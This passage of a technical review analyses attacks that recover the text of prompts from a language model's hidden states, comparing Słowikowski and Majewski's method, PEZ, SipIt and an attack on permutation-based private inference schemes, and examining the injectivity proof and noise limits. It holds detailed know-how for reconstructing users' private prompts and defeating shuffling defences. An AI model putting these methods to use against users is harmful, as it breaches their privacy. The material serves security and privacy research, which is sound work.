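| Fast | C4 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 35.0% | 9.7 |
| Baseline | C4 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 450 | 66.9% | 15.4 |
| High accuracy | C4 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 97.5% | 27.5 |

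Ten thousand candidates are about a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the 97.5% success rate is for a search followed by extensive testing. Taking the nearest token without testing it would give a lower rate, which Słowikowski and Majewski do not report.

### More steps or more candidates

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the larger number of candidates for the rise from 66.9% to 97.5%, and conclude that most baseline errors were near misses. But the high-accuracy setting also doubled the number of steps. In their test of the step limit, 2,000 steps with only 2,000 candidates gave about 84%. By that figure, the extra steps account for about 17 of the 31 points and the extra candidates for about 14.

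This split is uncertain. The 84% seems to come from a run with 50 prompts, which would give it a margin of error of about ten points either way. The contributions could also depend on which change comes first. A run with 1,000 steps and 10,000 candidates would help separate them, but the paper doesn't include one.

Słowikowski and Majewski's main evidence for the candidates is the rank of the right token during the search, where rank 0 means it is the nearest token to the vector. In the 50-prompt run, the median rank of the 443 tokens the method got right fell to 1 well before step 300. The median for the 26 it got wrong never came close to 1, even after 2,000 steps. They infer that more steps would not have helped with those tokens.

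The second thousand steps may still have been useful, even if that is true of the 26. Any token that reached a low rank between steps 1,000 and 2,000 counts among the 443 successes, and a small group of such tokens may not show up in the median. The baseline would have missed them.

The description of the errors as near misses is also hard to reconcile with the method. Słowikowski and Majewski report that across 2,000 prompts, the right token was usually near the top of the list at the first error. But if the right token ranks fifth, the test in step 4 reaches and accepts it, unless a closer token also passes. With 2,000 candidates, the first error in a prompt therefore usually means that at least 2,000 wrong tokens were nearer than the right one. Either "near the top" includes ranks in the thousands, in a vocabulary of 50,257, or that run used fewer candidates. Only the larger list could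 fix errors where the right token ranked between 2,000 and 10,000.

### How one wrong token affects the rest

After the method accepts a wrong token, the right token at the next position no longer reproduces the observed state, because the text before it is different. The optimiser instead searches for a vector that compensates for the earlier error. The right token may then rank far down the list, and it can fail the test even if the method reaches it. If no other candidate passes, the method accepts the nearest token and the error spreads to later positions.

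The error counts fit this explanation. In the baseline run, the method got 542 tokens wrong in about 150 failed prompts, an average of 3.6 each. If the same number of errors had occurred independently across all 4,500 positions, only about 28% of the prompts would have been free of errors, but 66.9% were.

If each further block of ten tokens were as hard to recover as the first, the high-accuracy setting would recover about 78% of hundred-token prompts exactly, and the baseline about 2%. The real rates could be lower, since Słowikowski and Majewski found that the search converged more slowly at later positions.

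The discrete loss shows where the first error occurred. Słowikowski and Majewski computed its running total over each of 2,000 prompts. For exact recoveries, the total stayed around 10⁻¹¹. In failed prompts, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising, ending about ten orders of magnitude higher. An attacker who doesn't know the original text can therefore still tell whether a recovery succeeded. The published method accepts the nearest token and continues, but an attacker could stop at the first jump and test the rest of the vocabulary.

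When a token is recovered correctly, rounding lowers the loss, so the rounding gap is negative. The search stops once the soft loss falls below 10⁻⁴, and at many positions it ran out of steps first. Rounding to the right token then reduced the loss by at least seven orders of magnitude. The soft loss alone is a much weaker test of success, because some positions with a low soft loss still rounded to the wrong token.

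The gap in loss between correct and wrong recoveries would probably be smaller if the hidden states were less exact. The attacker and the source of the hidden states used the same model at full precision. Noise or lower precision would raise the loss for correct recoveries but leave it about the same for wrong ones.

### Errors in common words

Of the 542 wrong tokens, 417 replaced tokens that begin with a space. GPT-2 has separate tokens for many words with and without a preceding space, so most of these errors are at the start of a word. The tokens replaced most often were "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Names, technical terms and digits were rarely replaced.

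Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this to the geometry of the embedding matrix. Common function words lie in a crowded region where many vectors point in nearly the same direction, so a small error in the search can put other tokens ahead of the right one. Because the method tests its candidates, this would make it choose the wrong token only if the region were so crowded that a small shift put thousands of tokens ahead.

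The counts don't establish that function words are harder to recover, because Słowikowski and Majewski don't say how common these tokens were in the prompts. Tokens that begin with a space account for 417 of the 542 errors (77%), but most tokens in ordinary English begin with a space, including three of the five in "The sky is blue." "The" and the comma are so frequent that they would top the list of errors even if every token were equally hard. The 542 errors also include tokens that failed only because of an earlier mistake. A failure rate for each token, counting only the first error in each prompt, would show whether function words are harder to recover.

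Some independent evidence suggests that the start of a word is special in GPT-2. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) tested whether the embeddings around each token resemble a smooth surface. The GPT-2 tokens that failed this test can appear only at the beginning of words. But the paper didn't study inversion, and a token whose neighbourhood is irregular doesn't necessarily have many close neighbours.

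Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that unusual strings such as random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary text, but this is a guess because they tested only Wikipedia and web text. Qu and colleagues had mixed results with names and other key terms.

### Rounding softmax weights

The closest direct measurement of the effect of rounding softmax weights to tokens comes from a different task, finding sentences that strongly activate chosen neurons in BERT. In *What does BERT dream of?*, Bäuerle and Wexler searched for these sentences using the Gumbel-softmax with a falling temperature. At each step they recorded the neuron's activation for the soft mixture and for the top-ranked tokens, which is equivalent to comparing soft and discrete loss.

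At high temperatures, the mixture activated the neuron much more strongly than the rounded tokens did. The two activations converged as the temperature fell. In one successful run, activation rose from 0.0436 for the starting sentence to 0.0570 for the final one. But the search could not consistently match the activation of its starting sentence, even though every starting sentence was among the ten most activating in a large collection.

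A falling temperature can thus close the rounding gap by making the search settle on a wrong token. In one run, Bäuerle and Wexler let the search change a single word, then tested every token in BERT's vocabulary at that position. "Hands" activated the neuron most strongly, but the search had given it very little weight early on and could not return to it later. The final candidates were the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. The softmax gradient makes it likely that a search will lose good tokens in this way.

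A good token's neighbours in the embedding space can also give little indication that it is good. For another neuron, the token "for" gave a high activation, but none of the tokens closest to it was among the thirty best. A search that approaches "for" through similar tokens would increase the activation very little until it had almost reached "for".

Bäuerle and Wexler also tried inversion. They saved the activations of a whole BERT layer and searched for the sentence that had produced them, starting from a random sentence of the same length. This worked better than activating single neurons, and early layers were easier to invert than late ones. In deeper layers, "for", "and" and commas were among the first tokens to come out wrong, and seemingly random words often replaced them. Some other words were replaced by near-synonyms, such as "duties" by "interests" and "sites" by "venues".

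The failures on function words resemble those in GPT-2, but Bäuerle and Wexler explain them differently. They suggest that these words matter little for the meaning of the sentence and so affect the layer's activations less. A wrong "for" would then raise the loss only slightly, so the search would be less likely to correct it. They published examples but no recovery rates, and their results were not fully reproducible.

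In a softmax search, the weights themselves show how much rounding will change the input. If the leading token has weight p, and u is the weighted average of all the other tokens, then

distance from the soft embedding to the leading token = (1 − p) · ‖e − u‖

where e is the leading token's embedding. At a weight of 99%, the input moves only 1% of the distance between u and e. At 50%, it moves half of that distance, and the soft loss says little about the rounded tokens. A model can magnify even small changes in its input, so only a run on the rounded tokens gives the discrete loss.

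SODA runs the model on the rounded tokens at every step, so a large rounding gap cannot cause it to accept a wrong text. But Skapars and colleagues report only how often it succeeded and don't compare the soft and discrete losses of failed searches, so readers can't tell how many of those searches came close to the target before rounding. No published work on softmax inversion of a language model's hidden states appears to make that comparison.

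Another option is to search only over real tokens. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) returned to the task of activating neurons and cited the loss of activation after rounding as a reason to avoid soft inputs. It used gradients only to shortlist 512 replacement tokens per position, then tested actual replacements. This removes the rounding gap, but the search often got stuck in local minima and needed a partial restart every 30 rounds.

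### Rounding during the search

The simplest way to round during a search is to replace each vector with its nearest token embedding after every step. This often prevents any progress. In the earlier example with a = (1, 0) and c = (0.5, 0.5), consider a search that starts at a with a learning rate of 0.1. The gradient of the squared distance to c is (1, −1) at a, so one step leads to (0.9, 0.1). The nearest token is still a, so rounding returns the search to a after every step.

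Wen and colleagues designed PEZ to keep these small steps. PEZ stores a free vector for each position and repeats the following:

1. Find the token embedding nearest to the stored vector.
2. Run the model on that real token and compute the gradient there.
3. Apply the gradient to the stored vector, not to the token.

In the example, the stored vector moves from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and then (0.7, 0.3), where c is the nearest token. The gradient at c is zero, so the search stops with the right answer. Wen and colleagues took the idea from neural networks with binary weights, which train better if the optimiser keeps a continuous copy of each weight. It is closely related to the straight-through variant of the softmax relaxation, which also runs the model on real tokens while adjusting continuous numbers.

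The methods described so far use rounding for different purposes.

| Method | Where it computes the gradient | What rounding affects |
|---|---|---|
| Słowikowski and Majewski | at the free vector | the token accepted at each position |
| SODA | at the softmax mixture | when the search stops |
| PEZ | at the nearest real token | the gradient |
| Rounding after every step | at a real token | the gradient and the stored vector |

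PEZ has no rounding gap, because it only measures the loss of real tokens. But its gradient is a less reliable guide, because the gradient at a token describes the effect of a tiny change, and PEZ uses it to choose a jump to another token. In the example, the loss is bowl-shaped and the gradient at *a* points straight to *c*. In a deep network, the loss can curve between tokens, where PEZ never measures it.

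On the sentiment task, PEZ did no better than two methods that round after every step. Its prompts gave an accuracy of about 88.1% on GPT-2 Large, compared with 87.6% and 88.3% for the other two. PEZ did better when Wen and colleagues moved the prompts to a larger model, OPT-6.7B, where its prompts reached about 72% and those from the other methods reached 65% and 62%.

For inversion, the results are worse. On the random inputs of Skapars and colleagues, PEZ recovered 14.1% exactly from the output logits, whereas the search that rounded its free vectors only at the end recovered 24.6%. PEZ took plain gradient steps and the other search used Adam, so rounding may not explain the whole difference.

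## Testing candidate tokens one position at a time

PIA and the method of Słowikowski and Majewski check candidate tokens from a limited list by running the model on them. If the right token isn't on the list, they accept the best or nearest one. SipIt, which Nikolaou and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, has no such limit. It tries tokens until one matches, and uses gradients only to decide which to try next.

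### A vocabulary of three tokens

Nikolaou and colleagues illustrate the idea with a vocabulary of a, b and c and the prompt "a b". The table adds invented hidden states of two numbers each. The observed states are (2.0, 1.0) at position 1 and (1.0, 3.0) at position 2.

| Token tried | State at position 1 | State at position 2, after a | State at position 2, after c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2.0, 1.0) | (3.0, 0.0) | (2.7, 0.4) |
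| b | (0.0, 2.0) | (1.0, 3.0) | (1.6, 2.4) |
| c | (1.8, 1.3) | (0.0, 1.0) | (0.2, 1.3) |

Because of the causal mask, the first state depends only on the first token. The search runs the model on each token by itself, and only "a" gives the first state, (2.0, 1.0). It then tries each token after "a", and only "b" gives the second state, (1.0, 3.0), so the prompt is "a b".

This takes at most six runs of the model, while there are nine possible two-token prompts, and the saving grows quickly with length.

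Because of rounding errors, even the right token may not reproduce the observed state exactly, so the search accepts any token whose state is within a small tolerance of the observed one. If the tolerance is too large, it can accept a wrong token. In the example, the states for a and c at position 1 are 0.36 apart, so a search with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept c if it tried c first. At position 2, the closest state it could then produce would be (1.6, 2.4), which is 0.85 from the observed one, so no token would pass.

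A tolerance below half the smallest distance between any two candidates' hidden states rules out accepting a wrong token, but finding that distance requires running the model on every token in the vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues suggest starting with a very small tolerance and raising it only if no token passes, or choosing it from the hidden states of known texts.

### How SipIt orders the candidates

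At each position, SipIt keeps a free embedding vector e and repeats these steps:

1. Run the tokens recovered so far, followed by e, through the model up to the chosen layer. Compute the gradient of half the squared distance between the resulting state and the observed one.
2. Move e one step against the gradient, after capping the gradient's length at 1.
3. Find the untested token whose embedding is nearest to e in ℓ2 distance, and run the model on that token in place of e.
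4. If the token's state is within the tolerance, accept it and go on to the next position. If not, mark it as tested and return to step 1.

After every 50 candidates, SipIt also moves e onto the embedding of the nearest untested token.

SipIt never tests a token twice at the same position, so it needs at most T × |V| tests for T positions and a vocabulary of |V| tokens. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under the conditions of their injectivity theorem, SipIt recovers the exact prompt within this limit with probability one. The proof works for any order that eventually covers the whole vocabulary, including a random one, so the gradient affects only the speed.

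Excluding tested tokens also lets the gradient search succeed when the vector ends up closer to some wrong tokens than to the right one, because SipIt tests and removes those wrong tokens first. In the earlier example with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.5, 0.5), rounding after every step kept returning the search to a. SipIt would reject a on the first test and try c on the second.

### Recovery from GPT-2

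Nikolaou and colleagues ran their main test on the smallest GPT-2, using 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. Ninety were meaningful sentences and ten were random token sequences. They compared SipIt with PEZ and with a version of SipIt that tests tokens in random order.

| Method | Token accuracy | Average seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100% | 28 |
| Random order | 100% | 3,890 |
| PEZ | 0% | 6,133 |

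The random version shows that perfect recovery comes from testing every token if necessary. It tests half the vocabulary on average, about 25,000 tokens per position, at roughly 8 milliseconds each. Using the gradient made the search 139 times faster. SipIt's times averaged 28 seconds but varied widely between prompts, with a spread of 36 seconds.

SipIt also recovered every token in 150 prompts of 100 tokens. Fifty came from WebText, GPT-2's training data, fifty from Wikipedia, and fifty were random sequences. Recovery took an average of 146 seconds per prompt for WebText, 129 for Wikipedia and 107 for random tokens. That is 1.1 to 1.5 seconds per token, about the same as for 20-token prompts.

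Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that random sequences are faster to recover because their hidden states are more spread out, which gives the search clearer gradients. This fits Słowikowski and Majewski's guess that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary text. But recovery times within each group varied by 39 to 92 seconds, so the difference between Wikipedia and random tokens could be due to chance.

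For prompts of 20 to 200 tokens, recovery took only slightly longer from the last layer than from the first, even though each test has to run more of the model. Nikolaou and colleagues think the search needs fewer steps at deep layers because those layers store richer information. Later layers can't add information about the prompt, so a better explanation might be that their states are further apart or give a more useful gradient.

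### Whether the comparison with PEZ is fair

Nikolaou and colleagues gave PEZ ample steps, about 251,000 for 20 tokens, which is a quarter of SipIt's maximum number of tests. They also replaced PEZ's original objective with the hidden-state distance that SipIt uses.

PEZ searches for all the tokens together, whereas SipIt settles each position before starting the next. While the first token is wrong, PEZ computes the second token's gradient using the wrong preceding text, and changing the token at one position can make an improvement at another useless. PEZ also keeps no list of rejected tokens, so it can return to the same wrong token indefinitely.

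Wen and colleagues designed PEZ for a less strict task, one that many different prompts can solve. In their main experiments, they looked for eight-token prompts that would make an image generator produce something similar to a given picture. They ran PEZ for 3,000 steps and got mixtures of real words and gibberish. One prompt for a picture of a camp under the night sky included "milkyway" and "campfire".

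The step size may have put PEZ at a further disadvantage. Nikolaou and colleagues copied it from SipIt to make the comparison fair, but it may not suit both methods. SipIt needs only a rough ranking of tokens from its vector, because it then tests them. PEZ has to move its vectors far enough to change the nearest token, and then keep them near the right one. Running PEZ on one position at a time would show how much of its failure comes from searching for the whole prompt at once.

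### Larger vocabularies and four-bit weights

Nikolaou and colleagues repeated the test on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 50 prompts of ten tokens. They stored the models' weights in FP4, which uses four bits per number. SipIt again recovered every token.

| Model | Vocabulary | Share tested | Tokens tested per position | Average seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32,000 | 0.19% | about 60 | 112 |
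| Llama-3.1-8B | 128,255 | 0.21% | about 270 | 549 |

A search in random order would test about 50% of the vocabulary, so the gradient reduces the number of tests by a factor of roughly 250. Vocabulary size still matters. Llama's vocabulary is four times as large as Mistral's, and on Llama SipIt tested more than four times as many tokens and took almost five times as long. A separate test without FP4 gave similar shares of the vocabulary, 0.21% for Mistral and 0.22% for Llama, but two models are too few to establish a general rule.

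Nikolaou and colleagues also present the FP4 runs as evidence that SipIt tolerates noise. But if the search used the same FP4 weights as the model that produced the hidden states, the right token would still reproduce its state almost exactly. The runs would then show only that coarse weights don't make different tokens indistinguishable. A stronger test of noise tolerance would run the search with the original weights on hidden states from the FP4 model.

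### Frequent checks compared with a single check

Słowikowski and Majewski compared the released SipIt code with their own method, which optimises a vector first and tests candidates only at the end. They tested both methods on recovering the same 100 ten-token prompts from C4, using the smallest GPT-2 and the same type of graphics card.

| Method | Exact match | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|
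| SipIt | 100% | 0.65 |
| Single check, up to 2,000 candidates | 73% | 17.8 |
| Single check, up to 10,000 candidates | 96% | 30.6 |

SipIt was 27 to 47 times faster because it can stop as soon as it tests the right token. Słowikowski and Majewski's method kept adjusting the vector until the soft loss fell below a threshold or the steps ran out, even when the right token was already among the nearest to the vector. In their runs, the right token was typically the second-nearest well before step 300. SipIt would probably have rejected the nearest token and accepted the right one by then.

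They describe SipIt as forcing the vector onto a real token at every step. But in the algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues published, the vector is reset every 50 candidates and stays continuous between resets. Only the test uses a real token.

Słowikowski and Majewski also attribute the gap in accuracy to how often each method checks. The limit on candidates is a more likely cause, because SipIt keeps testing tokens from the vocabulary in cases where their method accepts the nearest token. Without the limit, their method should also recover every prompt, though the hardest positions would take longer.

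In their view, the drawback of frequent checking is that the discrete loss no longer reveals errors. With a single check, a jump in this loss reveals the first wrong token. SipIt accepts only tokens that pass the test, so the loss at an accepted token is always small. The sign of an error in SipIt is instead that no token in the vocabulary passes. When this happens, the published pseudocode moves on to the next position without adding a token, so an attacker would have to add an instruction to stop. This sign is also slower to appear, since SipIt must first test the whole vocabulary.

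The greater loss is to research on the search itself, because SipIt usually stops before the vector has converged, and researchers can't tell whether a longer search would have ended at the right token or at a misleading mixture. Słowikowski and Majewski used their longer runs to track the rank of the right token and to find positions where a good fit still rounded to the wrong token. As a compromise, they propose checking more than once but less often than SipIt does.

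### Using the model's predictions to order the candidates

Earlier in 2025, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, recovered prompts without gradients by comparing candidate tokens' hidden states with the observed ones. At each position, they used the language model to predict which tokens were most likely to follow the text recovered so far, and tested those first. They accepted the first token whose state was within a set ℓ1 distance of the observed one. If no token was close enough, they took the closest in the vocabulary.

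This order reduced the average number of tests per position from half the vocabulary (128,000 tokens for Gemma-2-2B) to about 100. Thomas and colleagues also stored the attention keys and values for the recovered text so that the model didn't have to recompute them for every candidate, which made the attack about 20 times faster on ten sample prompts. With both changes, recovering a 50-token prompt typically took two minutes instead of many hours.

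They tested six layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens. The attack recovered every prompt from Gemma at all six layers. From Llama it recovered every prompt up to layer 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few errors mostly involved unexpected line breaks or hyphens, or accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". The model gave the right token a low probability, so the attack tested a wrong token first and accepted it because its hidden state was close enough. Testing the whole vocabulary and taking the closest token would avoid these errors but take much longer.

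This method stops at the first match, as SipIt does, although Nikolaou and colleagues write that it must score the whole vocabulary before choosing a token. Both methods test each token at most once per position. SipIt adds the gradient-based order and a proof that the right token is almost surely the only exact match. Thomas and colleagues assumed that the match was unique and supported this with experiments.

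For ordinary text, testing candidates in the order the model predicts them seems to work better than using SipIt's order. It took about 100 tests per position and no gradients, compared with about 270 tests for SipIt on Llama. The two-minute recovery averaged 2.4 seconds per token, while SipIt took 55 seconds on the FP4 version of Llama, although the experiments used different texts and set-ups. The predictions would help little with a random password, whereas SipIt was at least as fast on random tokens as on sentences. An attacker could alternate between the two orders, much as PIA combines nearby tokens with likely ones.

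### What the procedure needs

The attacker needs the model's weights up to the observed layer, but withholding some of them may not prevent recovery. Thomas and colleagues examined two privacy schemes, STIP and Centaur, that hide the embedding matrix from the server. In many models, the output matrix is the embedding matrix transposed, so the server can get the embeddings from it. Otherwise, the server can collect them from the inputs that users send over time.

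The attacker also needs hidden states for every position, but they don't have to be in order. The STIP, Centaur and PermLLM schemes shuffle the hidden states on the assumption that nobody could try all the possible arrangements. If a scheme shuffles the positions, Thomas and colleagues' attack compares each candidate token's hidden state with all those not yet matched, starting with the search for the first token's, which is the only one that depends on a single token. If a scheme shuffles the numbers within each hidden state, the attack sorts the numbers in both hidden states before comparing them. With both kinds of shuffling, it recovered 99.0% to 99.9% of prompts from Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% from Llama, depending on the layer.

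Finally, each test needs the correct text before that position. If an observer sees only the states for positions 11 to 20, the first of these depends on eleven unknown tokens. In GPT-2, that leaves about 5 × 10^51 combinations to try, instead of 50,257.

In *Hidden No More*, the conference version of their work, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) base a defence called Cascade on this requirement. It divides the positions among several machines so that none of them has the full sequence of hidden states. They report that Cascade withstands both their own attack and earlier ones.

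## Whether hidden states keep the whole prompt: the injectivity proof and its limits

SipIt recovered every test prompt from the hidden states at all positions. It is less obvious that the last position's state alone identifies the prompt, since that one vector must reflect every earlier token. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that it almost surely does, for transformers that calculate with exact real numbers.

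### The theorem

Write r(s; θ) for the last layer's hidden state at the final token of prompt s, in a model with weights θ. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The model is a causal decoder-only transformer with a fixed maximum prompt length, at least one attention head per layer, and vectors of at least four numbers.
- Every component is real-analytic, a smoothness condition explained below.
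- The initial weights come from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

Then, with probability one over the initial weights, every pair of different prompts s and s′ satisfies

r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

There are exceptions, such as when two tokens have exactly the same embedding, so that swapping one for the other never changes any hidden state. But random initial weights have probability zero of producing such a coincidence, just as a random real number between 0 and 1 has probability zero of being exactly 0.5.

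### Why collisions are rare

Two prompts collide if they have the same last state. For a given pair, the squared distance between their states is a function of the weights:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

A function is real-analytic if, near every point, it equals a power series. Polynomials, exponentials and sines are all real-analytic. If a real-analytic function is zero throughout some region, however small, it is zero everywhere. The ReLU function, max(0, x), isn't real-analytic, because it is zero for all negative x but not for positive x.

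Unless h is zero everywhere, its zeros therefore have measure zero, so they take up no volume in the space of possible weights. For example, if a model consists only of two one-number embeddings, a and b, then h is (a − b)². It is zero only on the line a = b, which has no area, so a random point in the plane misses it with probability one.

Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are real-analytic, and so are quotients if the denominator is never zero. A transformer layer consists of such operations, so h is real-analytic too. It remains to rule out that h is zero everywhere, and a single choice of weights that separates the two prompts is enough for that. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one in each of two cases:

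1. **The prompts differ in length or in their last token.** Set all the weights inside the layers to zero, so that each layer passes its input through unchanged. Then give the two last positions different token embeddings or position vectors.
2. **The prompts have the same length and last token but differ earlier.** Switch off everything except one attention head in the first layer. Choose the position vectors so that the last position puts almost all its attention on the first place where the prompts differ, and let the head copy information about the token there.

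The second construction, as published, misses a case. It requires the first prompt's token at the differing position to have the same embedding as the shared last token, and the second prompt's token at that position to have a different one. That is impossible for "a b" and "b b", because the second prompt's first token is the same as the last token. Swapping the two prompts fixes this, so the theorem is unaffected.

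There are finitely many prompts up to the maximum length, and so finitely many pairs. Their collision sets together still have measure zero.

### Why gradient descent does not create collisions

Training could in principle push the weights onto the collision set. Suppose a model has one weight θ and the loss is θ²/2, so the gradient is θ. A step of size 1 moves every starting value to θ − θ = 0. If zero were in the collision set, training would always end there. A step of size 0.5 only halves each value, so a spread-out distribution of starting values stays spread out.

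For the full model, the proof uses the Jacobian determinant of a gradient step, which measures how much the step stretches or shrinks volume around a point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the step cannot flatten a region into a set without volume. The determinant is also real-analytic, so one non-zero value is enough to show that its zeros have measure zero. With all weights set to zero and step size η, it equals

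(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d

Here d is the dimension of the hidden state, and w is the uniform distribution over tokens minus the target distribution. If the target is a single token from a vocabulary of n, then ‖w‖² is 1 − 1/n, so the determinant is positive for every step size below 1. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of gradient steps, even if the step size varies during training, and for batches of any size.

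### What the proof covers

| Part of the model | Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | gradient descent on full or partial batches | Adam, gradient clipping |
| Activation function | tanh, GELU, SiLU, SwiGLU, GeGLU | ReLU |
| Feed-forward layers | ordinary networks | routing among experts |
| Position information | learned position vectors | rotary embeddings |
| Numbers | real numbers | every format a computer uses |

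Developers usually train large language models with Adam or AdamW. A follow-up by von Strauss (2025), *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the theorem to any optimiser whose steps never move a region with volume into a set without volume. In a remark, von Strauss argues that Adam qualifies if its running averages count as extra variables alongside the weights. But the extended theorem requires the weights and averages together to have a density at the start, and they don't, because Adam starts the averages at exactly zero. A proof for Adam would have to address this. Von Strauss explicitly excludes clipping and low-precision training.

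Nikolaou and colleagues checked the activation functions of 18 well-known models, found that all are real-analytic, and concluded that the proof covers these models. But the proof also depends on the other components. Seven of the 18, including Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3, are mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny change in the weights can abruptly switch which sub-networks a token goes to, so the output isn't real-analytic.

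A model can be inverted even if the proof doesn't cover it. The proof doesn't cover Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, but Qu and colleagues still recovered most tokens from OPT-66B.

Rotary embeddings are a more serious exception. Llama, Mistral and Qwen use them instead of adding a position vector to the input. These embeddings rotate the attention queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position but do not change the values, so some prompts collide whatever the weights are.

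A prompt of one token and a prompt that repeats that token have the same last hidden state. Every position starts with the same vector, so all the values in the first layer are equal. Attention averages these values, which gives the same result for any attention weights. All positions therefore leave the first layer with the same hidden state, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

A special start token before each prompt breaks this symmetry. Llama's tokenizer adds one, but Qwen2.5's doesn't by default. Von Strauss proved that at each layer, collisions occur either at every setting of the weights or only on a measure-zero set of them. A rotary model without a start token has collisions at every setting. An observer with the full grid of hidden states can still count the repetitions from its rows.

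The last row of the table affects every real model. Computers store weights in formats with finitely many values, so the weight settings a computer can represent also have measure zero. The theorem would still be true if every one of them produced collisions. It therefore doesn't rule out collisions in GPT-2 or Llama, and checking for them takes experiments.

### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and Python code on GitHub. They compared the last states of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs per layer, and found no collisions. The table gives the smallest distance between any two states. The two largest models had FP4 weights.

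| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Phi-4 (14B, FP4) | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (FP4) | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

The collision threshold was a distance of 0.000001, far below any of these values. Elsewhere, the paper lists the smallest last-layer distance for Llama-3.1-8B as 1.274 instead of 0.620, without explaining the difference.

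The distances grow with depth, but so do the lengths of the hidden states. When von Strauss divided the distances by the average length of the states, the results stayed roughly constant from layer to layer in Llama-3 and Qwen models. The larger distances in deeper layers still help against noise of a fixed size.

Most pairs in a random sample are unrelated texts, which should be easy to tell apart. In the closest pairs Nikolaou and colleagues examined, the two texts were nearly identical pieces of Python code, one with extra line breaks at the end. They therefore ran a more targeted test on GPT-2 and Gemma3-1B. They took the ten prompts with the closest last states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, compared the results, and again found no collisions.

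They report testing more than 343 billion pairs per model, but that number fits only Gemma. Gemma's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens gives 34.4 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens give 1.26 billion per prompt, or about 12.6 billion in total. These counts also imply that they compared only continuations of the same prompt, which differ only in the last token. This is the comparison SipIt relies on, but it doesn't test whether the last state preserves differences from much earlier in the prompt.

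In a third test, Nikolaou and colleagues took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same instruction, to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", so that every prompt led to the same next word, "dog". At the last layer, the smallest distance between two prompts' last states was 3.5 for Mistral-7B, 6.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and 18.9 for Phi-4-mini, so these states still differed according to the earlier text. Each pair of passages differed in many places, so changing a single early token would be a harder test.

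Von Strauss also found no collisions among up to 100,000 film reviews and web texts in Llama-3 and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. The test used bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits, and counted two states as equal only if every bit matched. It couldn't have detected the repeated-token collisions in Qwen, because it compared only prompts of the same length.

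The effect of prompt length is less clear. In GPT-2, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance rises over the first few tokens and then levels off. Von Strauss divided the distance between two states by the number of positions where their prompts differ, and found that this ratio tends to fall as prompts get longer. But the pairs were random texts, which differ at almost every position, so the divisor grows with length and the ratio would fall even if the distances stayed the same. Testing whether one changed token matters less in a long prompt would require pairs that differ in only one token.

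### How much noise recovery can withstand

The theorem guarantees that two states are different, but they may be too close to tell apart. If they differ only in the twentieth decimal place, rounding to fewer places hides the difference. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also proved a theorem about how much error SipIt can withstand.

Suppose the tokens before position t are known. Each candidate for the next token gives a hidden state, and Δ is the smallest distance between any two of these states. The observed state is the true token's state plus an error e. If

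‖e‖ < Δ/2

then the true token's state is closer to the observation than any other candidate's. Every other candidate is at least Δ from the true state, and the error covers less than half of that distance.

In the earlier example with three tokens, the states at position 1 were (2.0, 1.0) for a, (0.0, 2.0) for b and (1.8, 1.3) for c. The closest two, a and c, are 0.36 apart, so recovery is correct for any error shorter than half that distance, 0.18. If the true token is a and the error is (−0.08, 0.12), its length is 0.14 and a remains the closest. An error of (−0.12, 0.18) has length 0.22 and puts the observation closer to c.

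SipIt's tolerance must therefore lie between the length of the error and Δ/2. An attacker who takes the closest match in the whole vocabulary needs no tolerance.

Measurements on GPT-2 give a rough idea of Δ. Nikolaou and colleagues added each of 1,000 tokens to 100 prompts and recorded the smallest distance between the resulting states for each prompt. The average of these distances rose from 1.85 at the first layer to 4.64 at the twelfth. The true Δ is probably smaller, because the full vocabulary contains fifty times as many candidates and some prompts may have a much smaller gap than the average.

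The limit of Δ/2 is based on the worst possible error, one that points straight at the nearest wrong candidate, which random noise rarely does. Suppose each of a state's 4,096 entries gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The error is then about 64σ long, but its component in the direction of any one wrong candidate is typically about σ. If σ is Δ/12, the error is more than five times as long as Δ, yet a wrong candidate becomes closer than the correct one only if the component toward it exceeds Δ/2, which is 6σ. Even with 128,000 wrong candidates, all at the minimum distance, this would happen at about one position in 8,000.

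### Rounding and noise as defences

Rounding a hidden state also introduces a predictable error. An attacker who knows the rounding rule can round each candidate's state the same way and look for an exact match. This fails only if two candidates round to the same vector.

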